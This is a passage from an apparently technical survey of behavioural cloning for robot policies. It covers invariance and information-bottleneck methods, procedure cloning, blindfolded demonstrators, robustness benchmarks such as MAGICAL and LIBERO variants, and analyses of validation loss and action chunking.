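3. A prediction term, which requires s, η and the action to be enough to predict the next observation.
4. An independence term, which reduces the information that s and η share.
5. An energy term, which penalises actions if the predicted next observation looks unlike anything in the demonstrations.

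The classifier could identify every maze if s contained the wall colour. With equally many demonstrations from grey and blue mazes, its uncertainty is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when it can only guess. The prediction term stops the encoder from discarding all information, because the model still has to reproduce the next picture. The wall colour can pass through η instead of s.

The method assumes that the recordings contain everything the expert based its actions on and that the environments differ only in nuisance factors. In particular, s must have the same distribution in every environment. If the goal were usually on the right in grey mazes and on the left in blue ones, its position would help the classifier identify the environment. The invariance term would then push the encoder to discard the goal's position, which the policy needs.

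Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three control tasks to which they added misleading copies of some variables. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a factor between −1 and 1 in the test environments. They also used an Atari game with the picture tilted ten degrees to the left or right in training and upright in the test. ICIL consistently did better than BC and other methods that learn only from recordings. In a pole-balancing task, they removed one part of the loss at a time, and performance fell most without the invariance term.

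Bica and colleagues also tested ICIL on predicting when doctors would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added 20 artificial variables that matched the doctor's decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. ICIL predicted 85.5 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 78.3 per cent for BC and 79.4 per cent for the best alternative.

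In all these tests, the researchers created the nuisance factors themselves, so the assumptions held by design. Two real hospitals would also differ in their patients and in how their doctors make decisions. ICIL has to train several networks besides the policy, and it needs at least two environments with different nuisance factors, so labelling the recordings from one maze as two environments would not help.

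### Limiting what a representation keeps

Another approach is to limit how much information the policy keeps about its input, without specifying which details are irrelevant. *Mutual information*, written I(X;Z), measures how much a representation Z reveals about the input X. In the five-by-five maze, with 24 equally likely cells and four equally likely wall colours, a representation that keeps both the cell and the colour contains about 6.6 bits. Dropping the colour removes two bits without making the expert's move any harder to predict.

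Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, use this idea, known as the information bottleneck, for robot arms. Their loss is

β I(X;Z) + ‖π(x) − a‖²,

where X combines the features from the camera, the robot's joints and any instruction, and Z is what the policy uses to choose an action. A larger β forces Z to keep less. Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for a large network, so an extra network estimates a lower bound on it. Reducing a lower bound doesn't strictly guarantee that the true value falls.

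The extra term raised average success for all six types of policy on a set of 14 single tasks, by one to five percentage points. On 40 tasks with written instructions, four types of policy gained four to nine points, although results varied considerably between training runs. On one group of these tasks, the best policy's estimated information fell to a quarter of its former value while its success rate rose by almost eight points.

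The method is easy to add to an existing policy, but its benefit depends on β. Values around 0.0001 gave steady improvements, and the benefit disappeared outside a certain range. Bai and colleagues report smaller gains on tasks that depend on spatial arrangement and suggest that compression can destroy the structure those tasks need. Their results are less clear, since the simplest policy gained almost 12 points on those tasks, about as much as on tasks that vary the goal or the object.

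They also say they have largely left open how well the method copes with changed environments. There is reason for caution, because the formula measures information over the training data. If the walls were grey in every recording, their colour contains no information, so the penalty has nothing to remove. If blue walls always meant that the goal was on the left, the colour would be a compact summary of where to go, and the bottleneck might keep it and discard the position of the goal.

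## Tests in environments that differ from training

A low loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't show how well a policy will perform in a changed environment, so researchers run policies in scenes that differ from the training scene in one feature at a time. For example, if a policy that moves blocks has a lower success rate when the blocks change colour but not when they change shape, it depends on colour.

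### MAGICAL: eight tasks in altered workspaces

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) built a flat simulated workspace in which a small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. The eight tasks include driving into a coloured region, pushing a block to the opposite corner, arranging blocks in a line and sorting them by colour or shape. For each task, people recorded demonstrations with a keyboard, always from the same starting arrangement. Each policy trained on ten demonstrations and received the four latest camera frames as input. A score of 0 means the robot did no better than standing still, and 1 means a perfect run.

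One test moved the robot and every object by up to five per cent of the possible range. Others changed the blocks' shapes, changed the colours or placed everything at random. The table gives average scores for BC and four variants.

| Policy | Original | Small shifts | New shapes | New colours | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Without augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
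| Augmentation without shifts and rotations | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Fixed view of the whole workspace | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Trained on all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

New layouts lowered BC's scores by far the most. In a task where the robot must find a copy of a given block, BC scored 0.89 in the original arrangement and 0.04 in new ones. In another task, where the robot must push a wrongly coloured block out of its region, the policy drove along much the same forward arc wherever it started. Changing the number of blocks as well as their shapes, colours and positions reduced the average score to 0.08. Slight changes to friction and motor strength, which aren't visible in the images, had little effect, and the average score was about 0.6.

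The score for new colours is harder to interpret because colour matters in some tasks and not in others. Colour is irrelevant both to pushing a single block to a corner and to sorting blocks by shape, but the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 in the first task and from 0.35 to 0.06 in the second. Some policies froze or moved the wrong way when an object had an unfamiliar colour.

Toyer and colleagues also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy practises in the original environment while a second network learns to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The policy encounters the results of its own mistakes during this practice, which should reduce policy-induced shift. GAIL scored 0.72 in the original arrangement, higher than BC, and 0.69 after small shifts. But it scored only 0.22 in new layouts and 0.27 with new colours, so practising in the original environment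 did not prepare the policy well for these changes.

### What augmentation, viewpoint and extra tasks added

Augmentation helped most with small shifts, raising the score from 0.37 to 0.56. Most of that gain came from moving the training images by up to five per cent and rotating them by up to five degrees, which resembles the test. Augmentation added almost nothing in new layouts. Larger shifts in training wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the recorded action is no longer right once an object has moved far enough.

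Random colour changes during training made little difference, but they rotated the hue by at most 0.15 radians (about nine degrees), while the test could turn a red block blue. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether stronger recolouring would have worked.

By default the camera view moved and turned with the robot. In the task of driving into a region, policies with this view tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. They scored 0.48 in new layouts. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, policies scored 0.09 and often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. However, average scores with new colours were slightly better with the fixed view.

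Training one network on all eight tasks exposed it to more colours but lowered the score with new colours from 0.39 to 0.30. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart, which would be a shortcut like choosing a task by camera position.

They conclude that the standard remedies are "effective at creating narrow perceptual invariances" but don't enable transfer to settings where the robot has to behave quite differently. They contrast this with 14-month-old infants, who can copy what they have seen someone do with an object even when its colour, its shape or the room has changed. Infants can draw on a lot of earlier experience, whereas these networks were trained from scratch on ten demonstrations in one arrangement.

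### Cloning the expert's search

Choosing the right move in a maze with new walls requires recalculating the distances to the goal. Yang and colleagues train a policy to do this calculation. Their method, *procedure cloning*, is for experts that choose actions by a known procedure, such as a search program. It records the procedure's intermediate steps as well as the action.

For mazes, the expert uses breadth-first search:

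1. The search starts from the robot's cell and marks each neighbouring cell the robot can enter with the move that leads there.
2. It repeats this from the newly marked cells, skipping any that already have a mark, so the marked area grows by one move at a time.
3. When it reaches the goal, it traces the route back and labels each cell along the way with the move to make there.
4. When the trace reaches the robot's own cell, the move on that label is the expert's action.

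Suppose the robot is at a1 in the five-by-five maze. After one round of the search, b1 is marked "right". After two, c1 is marked "right" and b2 is marked "up". b2 is a dead end, so the search continues along the other branch and reaches e5 in the eighth round. Tracing the marks back from e5 to a1 then gives a1 the label "right".

Yang and colleagues save the grid of marks each time the search expands or traces back. This gives a series of grids x₁ to x_L, with the maze itself as x₀. The loss for one recorded action is

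−log p(a|x_L) − Σ log p(x_ℓ|x_{ℓ−1}), summed over ℓ from 1 to L.

The first term resembles the ordinary cloning loss, except that the action now depends on the final grid. The other terms are cross-entropy losses for predicting each grid from the one before. In a new maze, the policy repeatedly applies the same convolutional network to its own output until the robot's cell has a label, then makes the labelled move. If this takes too long, the policy moves at random.

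Training on recordings of a search makes the problem easier than in plain behavioural cloning, for two reasons. First, whether the search marks a cell next depends only on that cell and its immediate neighbours, so the network can handle any layout by applying a small rule repeatedly. Second, 20 recorded grids of a 16-by-16 maze give the network 5,120 cell labels to learn from, while plain behavioural cloning gets a single move.

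Yang and colleagues trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, with one demonstration in each, and tested on ten mazes with new layouts and random starting cells. They report 100 per cent success for procedure cloning. Plain BC succeeded in nearly all its training mazes but never reached the goal in new 32-by-32 mazes. Its network was evidently large enough to fit the demonstrations, so the problem was poor generalisation.

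Two variants of BC help to explain the result. One used random crops, shifts and zooms, and the other predicted the search grids as a separate output. Both improved on plain BC in 16-by-16 mazes but not in 32-by-32 ones. The second variant received the same extra labels as procedure cloning, so the labels weren't enough on their own, and the policy also had to calculate its action from the predicted search.

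The maze experiment leaves out much of what makes images difficult. The walls, the goal and the robot each had a separate input channel, so the network didn't have to find them in a camera picture. The experiment shows that a network can learn a reusable procedure from a few mazes. But a programmer could have run breadth-first search on the same input instead, and the method is more useful where nobody can run the original procedure after training.

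### From mazes to sweeping and games

One such case is a simulated task in which two robot arms sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. The expert was a script with access to the exact position of every object, while the policy received images and the positions of its own arms. Yang and colleagues trained the policy to predict the script's target, either the centre of the pile or a bowl, and use that prediction to choose a movement. With 1,000 demonstrations, 83.9 per cent of the particles ended up in the bowls, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier cloning method. These figures use the best result reached during training. The gain is much smaller than in the mazes, perhaps because the policy predicts only a target, not a whole plan.

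The other tests used MinAtar, five simplified Atari games on a ten-by-ten grid. The expert planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures. Saving the whole search would have been unwieldy, so Yang and colleagues kept only the best sequence of moves and the picture 15 steps ahead. The policy first predicts that picture, then the moves that lead to it, from last to first.

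The demonstrations were recorded in deterministic games. In one test, the game sometimes repeated the previous action, and in another, available for three of the games, the difficulty increased. Procedure cloning earned the most reward in every game under both conditions. With repeated actions, it also did better than the tree search that had produced its demonstrations, as the search performed poorly without further tuning.

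The main limitation is that someone must have the expert's procedure and find a suitable way to encode it. A search program can save its steps, but a person steering a robot arm leaves no record of theirs, though Yang and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their decisions. Predicting the intermediate steps also takes extra computing time. Because the policy trains on correct grids but later relies on its own predictions, one wrong mark could lead to others, as one wrong move can.

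Some newer robot policies also reason before they act. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from 2026, ACoT-VLA and ProGAL-VLA, among attempts to make control more robust through better training and reasoning. Its tests included neither, so they don't show whether the advantage found in mazes also holds for these models.

### Hiding information from the demonstrator

Another way to record a search is to make the expert search by moving. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the scene from the people giving demonstrations. The recordings still contained the full images, so the policy trained on more information than the demonstrators had.

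A person who sees the whole five-by-five maze goes straight from b1 to c1. A person who sees only the cells around the robot may try b2, find that it is a dead end and come back. The second demonstration is longer, but it contains the move out of b2 and shows a way of exploring that works in other mazes, whereas the direct route depends on where all the walls are. Exploring requires some memory of where the robot has been, so Zisselman and colleagues used recurrent networks.

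They support the idea with a bound on how much reward the clone loses compared with the best policy for each task, averaged over tasks. With high probability, and ignoring constants, the loss is at most

RH · [ε_E + ε_train + √(I|A| log(|A|/δ)/m) + log(|Π|m/δ)/n].

R is the highest total reward in a run, m is the number of tasks in the demonstrations and n is the number of demonstrations per task. ε_E is how often the demonstrator departs from the best action, and ε_train is the clone's error rate on the recordings. I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal representation of it, which measures how much the demonstrator knows about which task it is doing. Cutting I to a quarter or demonstrating four times as many tasks would halve the term that contains I.

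A blindfold lowers I but may raise ε_E, because the demonstrator takes detours. Zisselman and colleagues argue that detours do no harm if the reward depends only on finishing, not on speed. A complete blindfold would reduce I to zero, but the demonstrator would wander at random and often fail.

The bound is too loose to predict actual scores. With 200 mazes, four actions and 500 steps, the term containing I exceeds the largest possible loss unless I is below about 0.00005 nats. The bound also assumes a deterministic expert, a realisable policy and a finite set of actions. Lowering this upper bound doesn't prove that the clone will do better, so the case for blindfolding depends mainly on the experiments.

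### Mazes and pegs

The first experiments used two games from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. In one, a mouse must find a piece of cheese in a maze. In the other, the player must also collect keys and open coloured locks. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each game, once with the whole level visible and once with only a small area around the player. In the maze game, this area was one eighth as wide as the picture.

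Clones of both groups came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the clones of the blindfolded players did better in both games. Zisselman and colleagues also compared policies trained on 100 levels of the maze game:

| Demonstrations | Runs | Recorded steps | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who saw everything | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| The same, with more runs | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
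| Blindfolded players | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The second row rules out the simplest explanation, that blindfolded players just provided more steps. The result could still be due to their steps covering more of the maze and including more recoveries from wrong turns. Demonstrations by fully informed players starting from random cells would help separate the effects of better coverage from those of a more general way of exploring.

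In the other experiment, a real robot arm had to fit pegs of ten different shapes into matching holes. The demonstrators watched through cameras on the robot's wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software covered the hole in their view, so they had to turn the peg until it fitted. They turned it about 0.25 of a full rotation on average, compared with 0.14 for demonstrators who could see the hole. Zisselman and colleagues trained policies on two, three, four or five shapes and made 24 attempts with each shape. For every number of training shapes, policies cloned from the blindfolded demonstrators did better on new shapes than those cloned from demonstrators who could see the hole. The advantage was greatest with two training shapes.

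They also tried adding random noise to the demonstrator's view, a blindfold that needs no knowledge of the task. The figures are percentage success rates for policies trained on a square and a star.

| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator | Square | Star | Plus sign (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Moderate noise | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Strong noise | 95 | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
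| Very strong noise | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole covered | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

Moderate noise worked nearly as well as covering the hole, but very strong noise spoiled the demonstrations. The right amount of noise therefore has to be found for each task, and Zisselman and colleagues leave open how to find it.

The improvement on the training shapes, from 71 to 96 per cent for the square, shows that some of the benefit does not depend on the task being new. A demonstrator who feels for the right angle provides examples of correcting a badly aligned peg, which are useful with any shape. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves and knew what they hoped to find, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other demonstrators.

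This reverses the case in which an expert acts on something the learner can't see. The learner receives extra details that didn't influence the recorded actions, so its actions are less likely to depend on the layout of a particular maze or the outline of a particular hole.

### Large robot policies on LIBERO

Large vision-language-action models train on far more varied data than the policies in MAGICAL, so one might expect them to cope better with change. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models succeed in more than 90 per cent of runs on its standard version, but this is little evidence of transfer, because the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by very small changes in where objects start.

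Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the objects, their starting positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings in *LIBERO-PRO*. They tested *π0*, *π0.5* and OpenVLA, another widely used model. Moving the objects or changing the task reduced success rates to nearly zero in most cases. One exception was *π0.5*, which still succeeded in 38 per cent of runs on one group of tasks with changed positions. It also tolerated displacements about twice as large as the other two models did before failing completely.

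The models' failures suggest that they were repeating familiar movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where it usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with strings of meaningless letters hardly changed the robot's movements.

Apparent robustness to changed objects is harder to judge. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO's object replacements include several kinds of change. Some alter only an object's shape, some replace it with a different kind of object, and others swap the positions of two objects. A single average over these can't show whether a policy recognises objects or remembers their positions.

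### Cameras, starting poses and instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, and the second column shows a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
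| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Reworded instructions | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Outside camera's viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose caused the largest drops in performance. Moving the outside camera changes nearly every pixel but not the movement the robot should make, whereas a new starting pose requires a different movement from the first step. The wrist camera helped with viewpoint changes because its position on the robot did not change. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent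 of runs.

The layout test both added irrelevant objects and moved the object the robot had to handle. When the researchers made these changes separately, several models did almost as well as before with the added objects, but much worse with the moved one. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. Its success rate fell further than it would have if each change had reduced it by the same proportion as it did alone, so tests of single changes can overestimate success in a scene where several things differ.

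The fairly small effect of reworded instructions doesn't mean that the models understood them. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with an empty instruction as with the original one. When the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

Training on varied data helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with new starting poses. Augmentation had a similarly uneven effect in MAGICAL.

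By late 2026, the best scores on these tests were much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that reached 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus overall, 2.1 points above *π0.5*, and 96.2 per cent with new starting poses. Policies learned from demonstrations can therefore succeed from new starting poses. But *ΔWAM* reports that its method doesn't by itself solve the problem of viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of the scene, and suggests that these require reasoning about the scene as a whole.

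### Blur, delays and missing sensors

A policy that scores well on one set of changes may score poorly on another. Chen and colleagues tested seven policies on the 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success rates were 79 to 97 per cent in the normal scenes and 40 to 63 per cent in the disturbed ones. The best of the seven, *π0.5*, fell from 97 to 62.7 per cent.

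The table shows the average policy's success rate under some of these disturbances as a percentage of its normal rate, along with the figures for the worst and best policies.

| Disturbance | Average | Worst policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the picture covered | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors in the measured position of the hand | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed actions | 48% | 42% | 59% |
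| Irrelevant text added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

Some of these disturbances, such as covering part of the image, can remove information the robot needs, so even a perfect policy might do worse. Adding irrelevant text leaves the original instruction intact, but one added clause made OpenVLA-OFT fail in almost every run, while five of the seven policies kept at least 60 per cent of their normal success.

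OpenVLA-OFT did not need an instruction for some tasks in Fei and colleagues' experiment, but it failed in this study when the instruction contained extra text. A policy can apparently make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the text looks unfamiliar. The two studies also used different training and software, which may explain part of the difference.

Replacing all readings of the robot's own position with zeros also affected the policies unevenly. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, kept 7 per cent or less of their normal success, while the other four did about as well as they had with milder losses of the same readings. Averages across policies therefore don't show which input a particular policy depends on. Extra objects in the scene did the least harm overall, leaving 78 per cent of normal success, and changes in the objects' weight and friction left 70 per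 cent.

### Tests on real robots

A simulator can run thousands of trials, but it may not reproduce how objects touch and slide, how sensors misread or how motors lag. Tests on real robots include all of these effects, but *X2Real* (2026) notes that they are small and hard to repeat because laboratories have few robots and use different equipment and procedures.

Tests can change one thing at a time. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes six separate changes to a real workspace: moving the object about ten centimetres, adding other objects, switching off the room light, covering the table with a cloth, moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose. The instruction and the target object stay the same, so a drop in success points to a particular cause.

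*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that robot policies are generally more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background texture. This ranking resembles the one from simulation.

A small experiment in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows the same contrast on a real robot arm. The robot had to pick up a shuttlecock and place it on a plate. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 21 of 30 trials under familiar conditions and in 9 of 10 with a new colour. When the shuttlecock was further away than in training, the policy never reached it in 10 trials. After further training with a learned reward for success, the robot adjusted its reach and succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with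 the shuttlecock in the new position.

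## Whether more data or a lower loss solves the problem

When a robot can't reach a shuttlecock in a new place, recording more demonstrations or training the policy to a lower loss should help if the policy fails because it has seen too little of the expert. A simulator allows a direct test, because a program can play the expert and produce demonstrations for as long as training lasts. If the fault persists even then, a shortage of recordings can't be the whole cause.

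### Demonstrations without limit

Park and Levine built such a test, called OCBench, with 28 tasks, most of them for a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks, opens drawers or solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Earlier scripted experts, unlike people, often pushed the motors to their limits or added random noise to every action. The OCBench script picks random points for the arm to pass through, joins them with a smooth curve and follows it. It also varies the grip and the speed, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. Its runs stay close to smooth routes, and each action depends on the script's earlier plan as well as on the current state.

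One graphics processor can simulate up to 200,000 steps per second. In the experiments with unlimited data, the program generates 25,000 new runs for every 100,000 training updates and discards the old ones. This nearly eliminates the missing mass in the coverage bound, but only for states the script visits. The data contain some recoveries from the script's mistakes, but not from the learner's.

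Most of the experiments used exact positions instead of images, covered only one or two tasks and averaged two training runs. A smaller set of experiments with images reproduced three of the main results.

### Success can rise while the validation loss gets worse

The *validation loss* is the loss on demonstrations held back from training. A network *overfits* when it fits its training demonstrations more closely while its validation loss rises, which is usually the signal to stop training. Park and Levine trained flow policies on 30,000 runs of a two-block task and 10,000 runs of a task with a drawer and a window. In both cases the validation loss reached a minimum and then kept rising, but success generally did not fall. The policies did much worse when the validation loss was lowest than at the end of training.

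In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared many versions of their policies on real robots that threw bottles into a bin, loaded a dish rack and turned mugs upright, with 50 trials per task. Success again had no significant correlation with validation loss. One vision-language-action model's validation loss fell and then rose, while the robot's progress on the tasks kept improving.

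The junction in the larger maze shows how this can happen. The policy that nearly always went up had almost twice the loss of the one that matched the expert's frequencies, but both routes led to the goal. A network that becomes too confident about which good route the expert will take will have a higher loss, but it won't necessarily fail at the task.

Part of the problem is that the loss of a diffusion or flow policy measures its predictions at intermediate noise levels, not its final actions. Allshire and colleagues found that the distance between generated and recorded actions on held-out demonstrations tracked real success better than any other offline measure they tried. But using fewer steps to turn noise into an action lowers this distance without improving the robot's performance. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a similar measure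 often failed to track the performance of real robots in unfamiliar places or with unfamiliar objects.

In OCBench, action error tracked success better than the flow loss did, but success kept rising after action error levelled off. Running the policy in a simulator is more informative. Across 12 versions of their policies, Allshire and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between success in simulation and success on the real robot.

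### When a larger sample does slightly worse

Codevilla and colleagues found that more driving data could make a policy worse. Bai and colleagues got a similar result with robot arms. According to Park and Levine, both groups suspected that the larger datasets differed from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

OCBench removes that difference, since the same script can generate both datasets. On a one-block task, policies trained on 50,000 runs did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000. On the task with the drawer and window, policies trained on 30,000 runs did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, and each result averaged four independently drawn datasets, so an unlucky sample probably doesn't explain them.

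Park and Levine considered three explanations:

- **The loss is a poor measure.** Replacing the flow loss with action error did not fully account for the reversal.
- **The network is too small for the larger dataset.** The reversal remained with networks four times as large, at 540 million parameters. Capacity does matter in OCBench, where success on two tasks kept rising up to about 500 million parameters, even though the input was only a few dozen numbers.
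- **Overfitting keeps the robot near recorded routes.** A policy that has nearly memorised its data may follow the closest recorded movement, much like the cup-grasping policy that He and colleagues studied. This could keep it out of unfamiliar states.

The third explanation remains, but Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for it because they did not measure whether policies trained on less data stay closer to recorded routes. The reversal doesn't mean that small datasets are generally better, since even the smaller ones contained 10,000 runs of a single task.

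### Action chunks

A policy that predicts action chunks of length k has the form

π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ).

The robot carries out some or all of these actions before it uses a new observation. In the five-by-five maze, a chunk of eight moves could take the robot from a1 to e5 after a single picture. The robot couldn't choose wrongly at b1, because it would make no new choice there. But if its wheels slipped at c1, it would carry on with moves meant for other cells.

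In OCBench, a policy that chose a new action at every step almost completely failed on a one-block task and the simplest Tower of Hanoi task. A policy that chose actions in chunks of 25, or half a second of movement, did well. Both had unlimited data, so neither a small dataset nor overfitting can explain the difference.

One explanation is that chunks give the policy fewer chances to err. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) notes that chunks of k actions make the run effectively k times shorter. A run of the one-block task can last 1,250 steps. If each decision had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the run, a policy that decided at every step would fail 71 per cent of the time, while one that chose 25 actions at a time would make 50 decisions and fail five per cent of the time. This assumes that a whole chunk is no harder to get right than a single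 action, which becomes less plausible as chunks get longer.

The other explanation is that the expert follows a plan that the current state doesn't show. Suppose a person reaches a drawer handle, waits nine steps to make sure of the grip and pulls on the tenth. The state looks the same throughout, so a policy that sees only the current state can do no better than pull with probability 0.1 at every step. It pulls immediately in ten per cent of runs and is still waiting after 30 steps in four per cent. A chunk of actions predicted just before the robot reaches the handle can contain the whole pause and the pull. More recordings would only bring the one-step policy's estimate closer to 0.1, because the policy can't represent the expert's behaviour, which violates the realisability assumption.

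### Testing why chunks help

To test the second explanation, Park and Levine made the script draw a new random plan at every step, so that its next action no longer depended on an earlier plan. This narrowed the gap between one-step and chunked policies but did not close it. Hidden plans therefore seem to be part of the cause, and accumulating errors are a likely candidate for the rest.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated the explanations differently. They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations to predict chunks of 20 actions from images. They ran some of these as *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one-step policy, so it doesn't shorten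 the run.

On 90 LIBERO tasks, the person's action was easiest to predict from the image recorded ten steps earlier. If the person had responded only to the current state, an older image should not have been more informative. The table shows success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay in each case. The last column is for a policy that picks a random delay at each step.

| Tasks | Current image, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
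|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO, another 10 tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the 90 LIBERO tasks, delayed policies did better than chunks, so making fewer decisions can't be essential there. Chunks also greatly improved success on several tasks where the current image predicted the person's action about as well as an older image did, so hidden plans don't explain all of the improvement either.

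Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose a different explanation, that chunks limit compounding error by making the policy act on older observations. The robot had made fewer mistakes at the time of those observations, so they are more likely to resemble the demonstrations. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that the worst-case loss of a one-step policy over H steps grows as 2^H times its prediction error. With chunks or a delay of k steps, the factor is at most of the order (k + 1)^(H/k), provided the policy can predict that far ahead accurately. For H = 100 and k = 20, the two factors are about 10³⁰ and four million. If each action directly sets the robot's next position, the factors are only about H² for the one-step policy and H²/k for the others.

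That account doesn't explain the results on Tool Hang, where a fixed delay did much worse than chunks. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy acts as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that do better together than individually. During training, it learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on. The random delay uses all of these predictions and makes up most of the difference between the fixed delay and chunks.

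The reason the combination helps is less clear. Averaging the predictions gave a lower error on held-out demonstrations across four tasks, but on Tool Hang it succeeded in only 42 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for the random delay, so a lower prediction error doesn't explain the success. Combining several chunked policies trained from different starting weights still raised success on Transport from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent without new demonstrations.

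On a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials for each of three tasks, the random delay did at least as well as chunks. In OCBench it did well, but not as well as chunks. The control rate may explain part of this difference. OCBench runs at 50 steps per second. Lazzati and colleagues mostly used 15 to 20, and found that delayed policies could not match chunks at 50 to 60. People don't change their minds that often, so successive actions at such rates are closely related.

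Zhang and colleagues found that action chunks help even when the expert has no hidden plan and the learner is missing no information. On Tool Hang, their expert was a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state, and the learner received the full state. Carrying out several actions before observing the state again greatly improved the success rate. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come mainly from what the network learns by predicting further ahead.

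In their account, an imperfect policy can make small deviations grow by repeatedly reacting to them, while a stable system settles by itself during a chunk. Robot arms often have this stability because a separate controller moves the hand to each position the policy outputs. HalfCheetah lacks this stability, and chunks were disastrous there. Chunks are therefore a poor remedy when uncorrected errors grow quickly.

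### Lower or equal losses, different success

Giving the policy past states as well as the current one may not solve any problems caused by hidden plans. In OCBench, adding the previous 24 states could reduce success even though it lowered both the flow loss and the action error. Lazzati and colleagues also report that policies with a history usually perform very poorly. They blame the much larger number of possible inputs, which makes it harder to generalise from few demonstrations. That can't be the whole reason, because the OCBench policies had unlimited data.

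Unfamiliar inputs and copying the previous action both remain possible causes. A delayed policy also uses the past, but it doesn't see its latest actions and their results, which may be why it avoids the problem.

Park and Levine showed more directly that validation loss is an incomplete measure of success. When they changed only the scale of the inputs, the losses hardly changed but success changed greatly, even with unlimited data.

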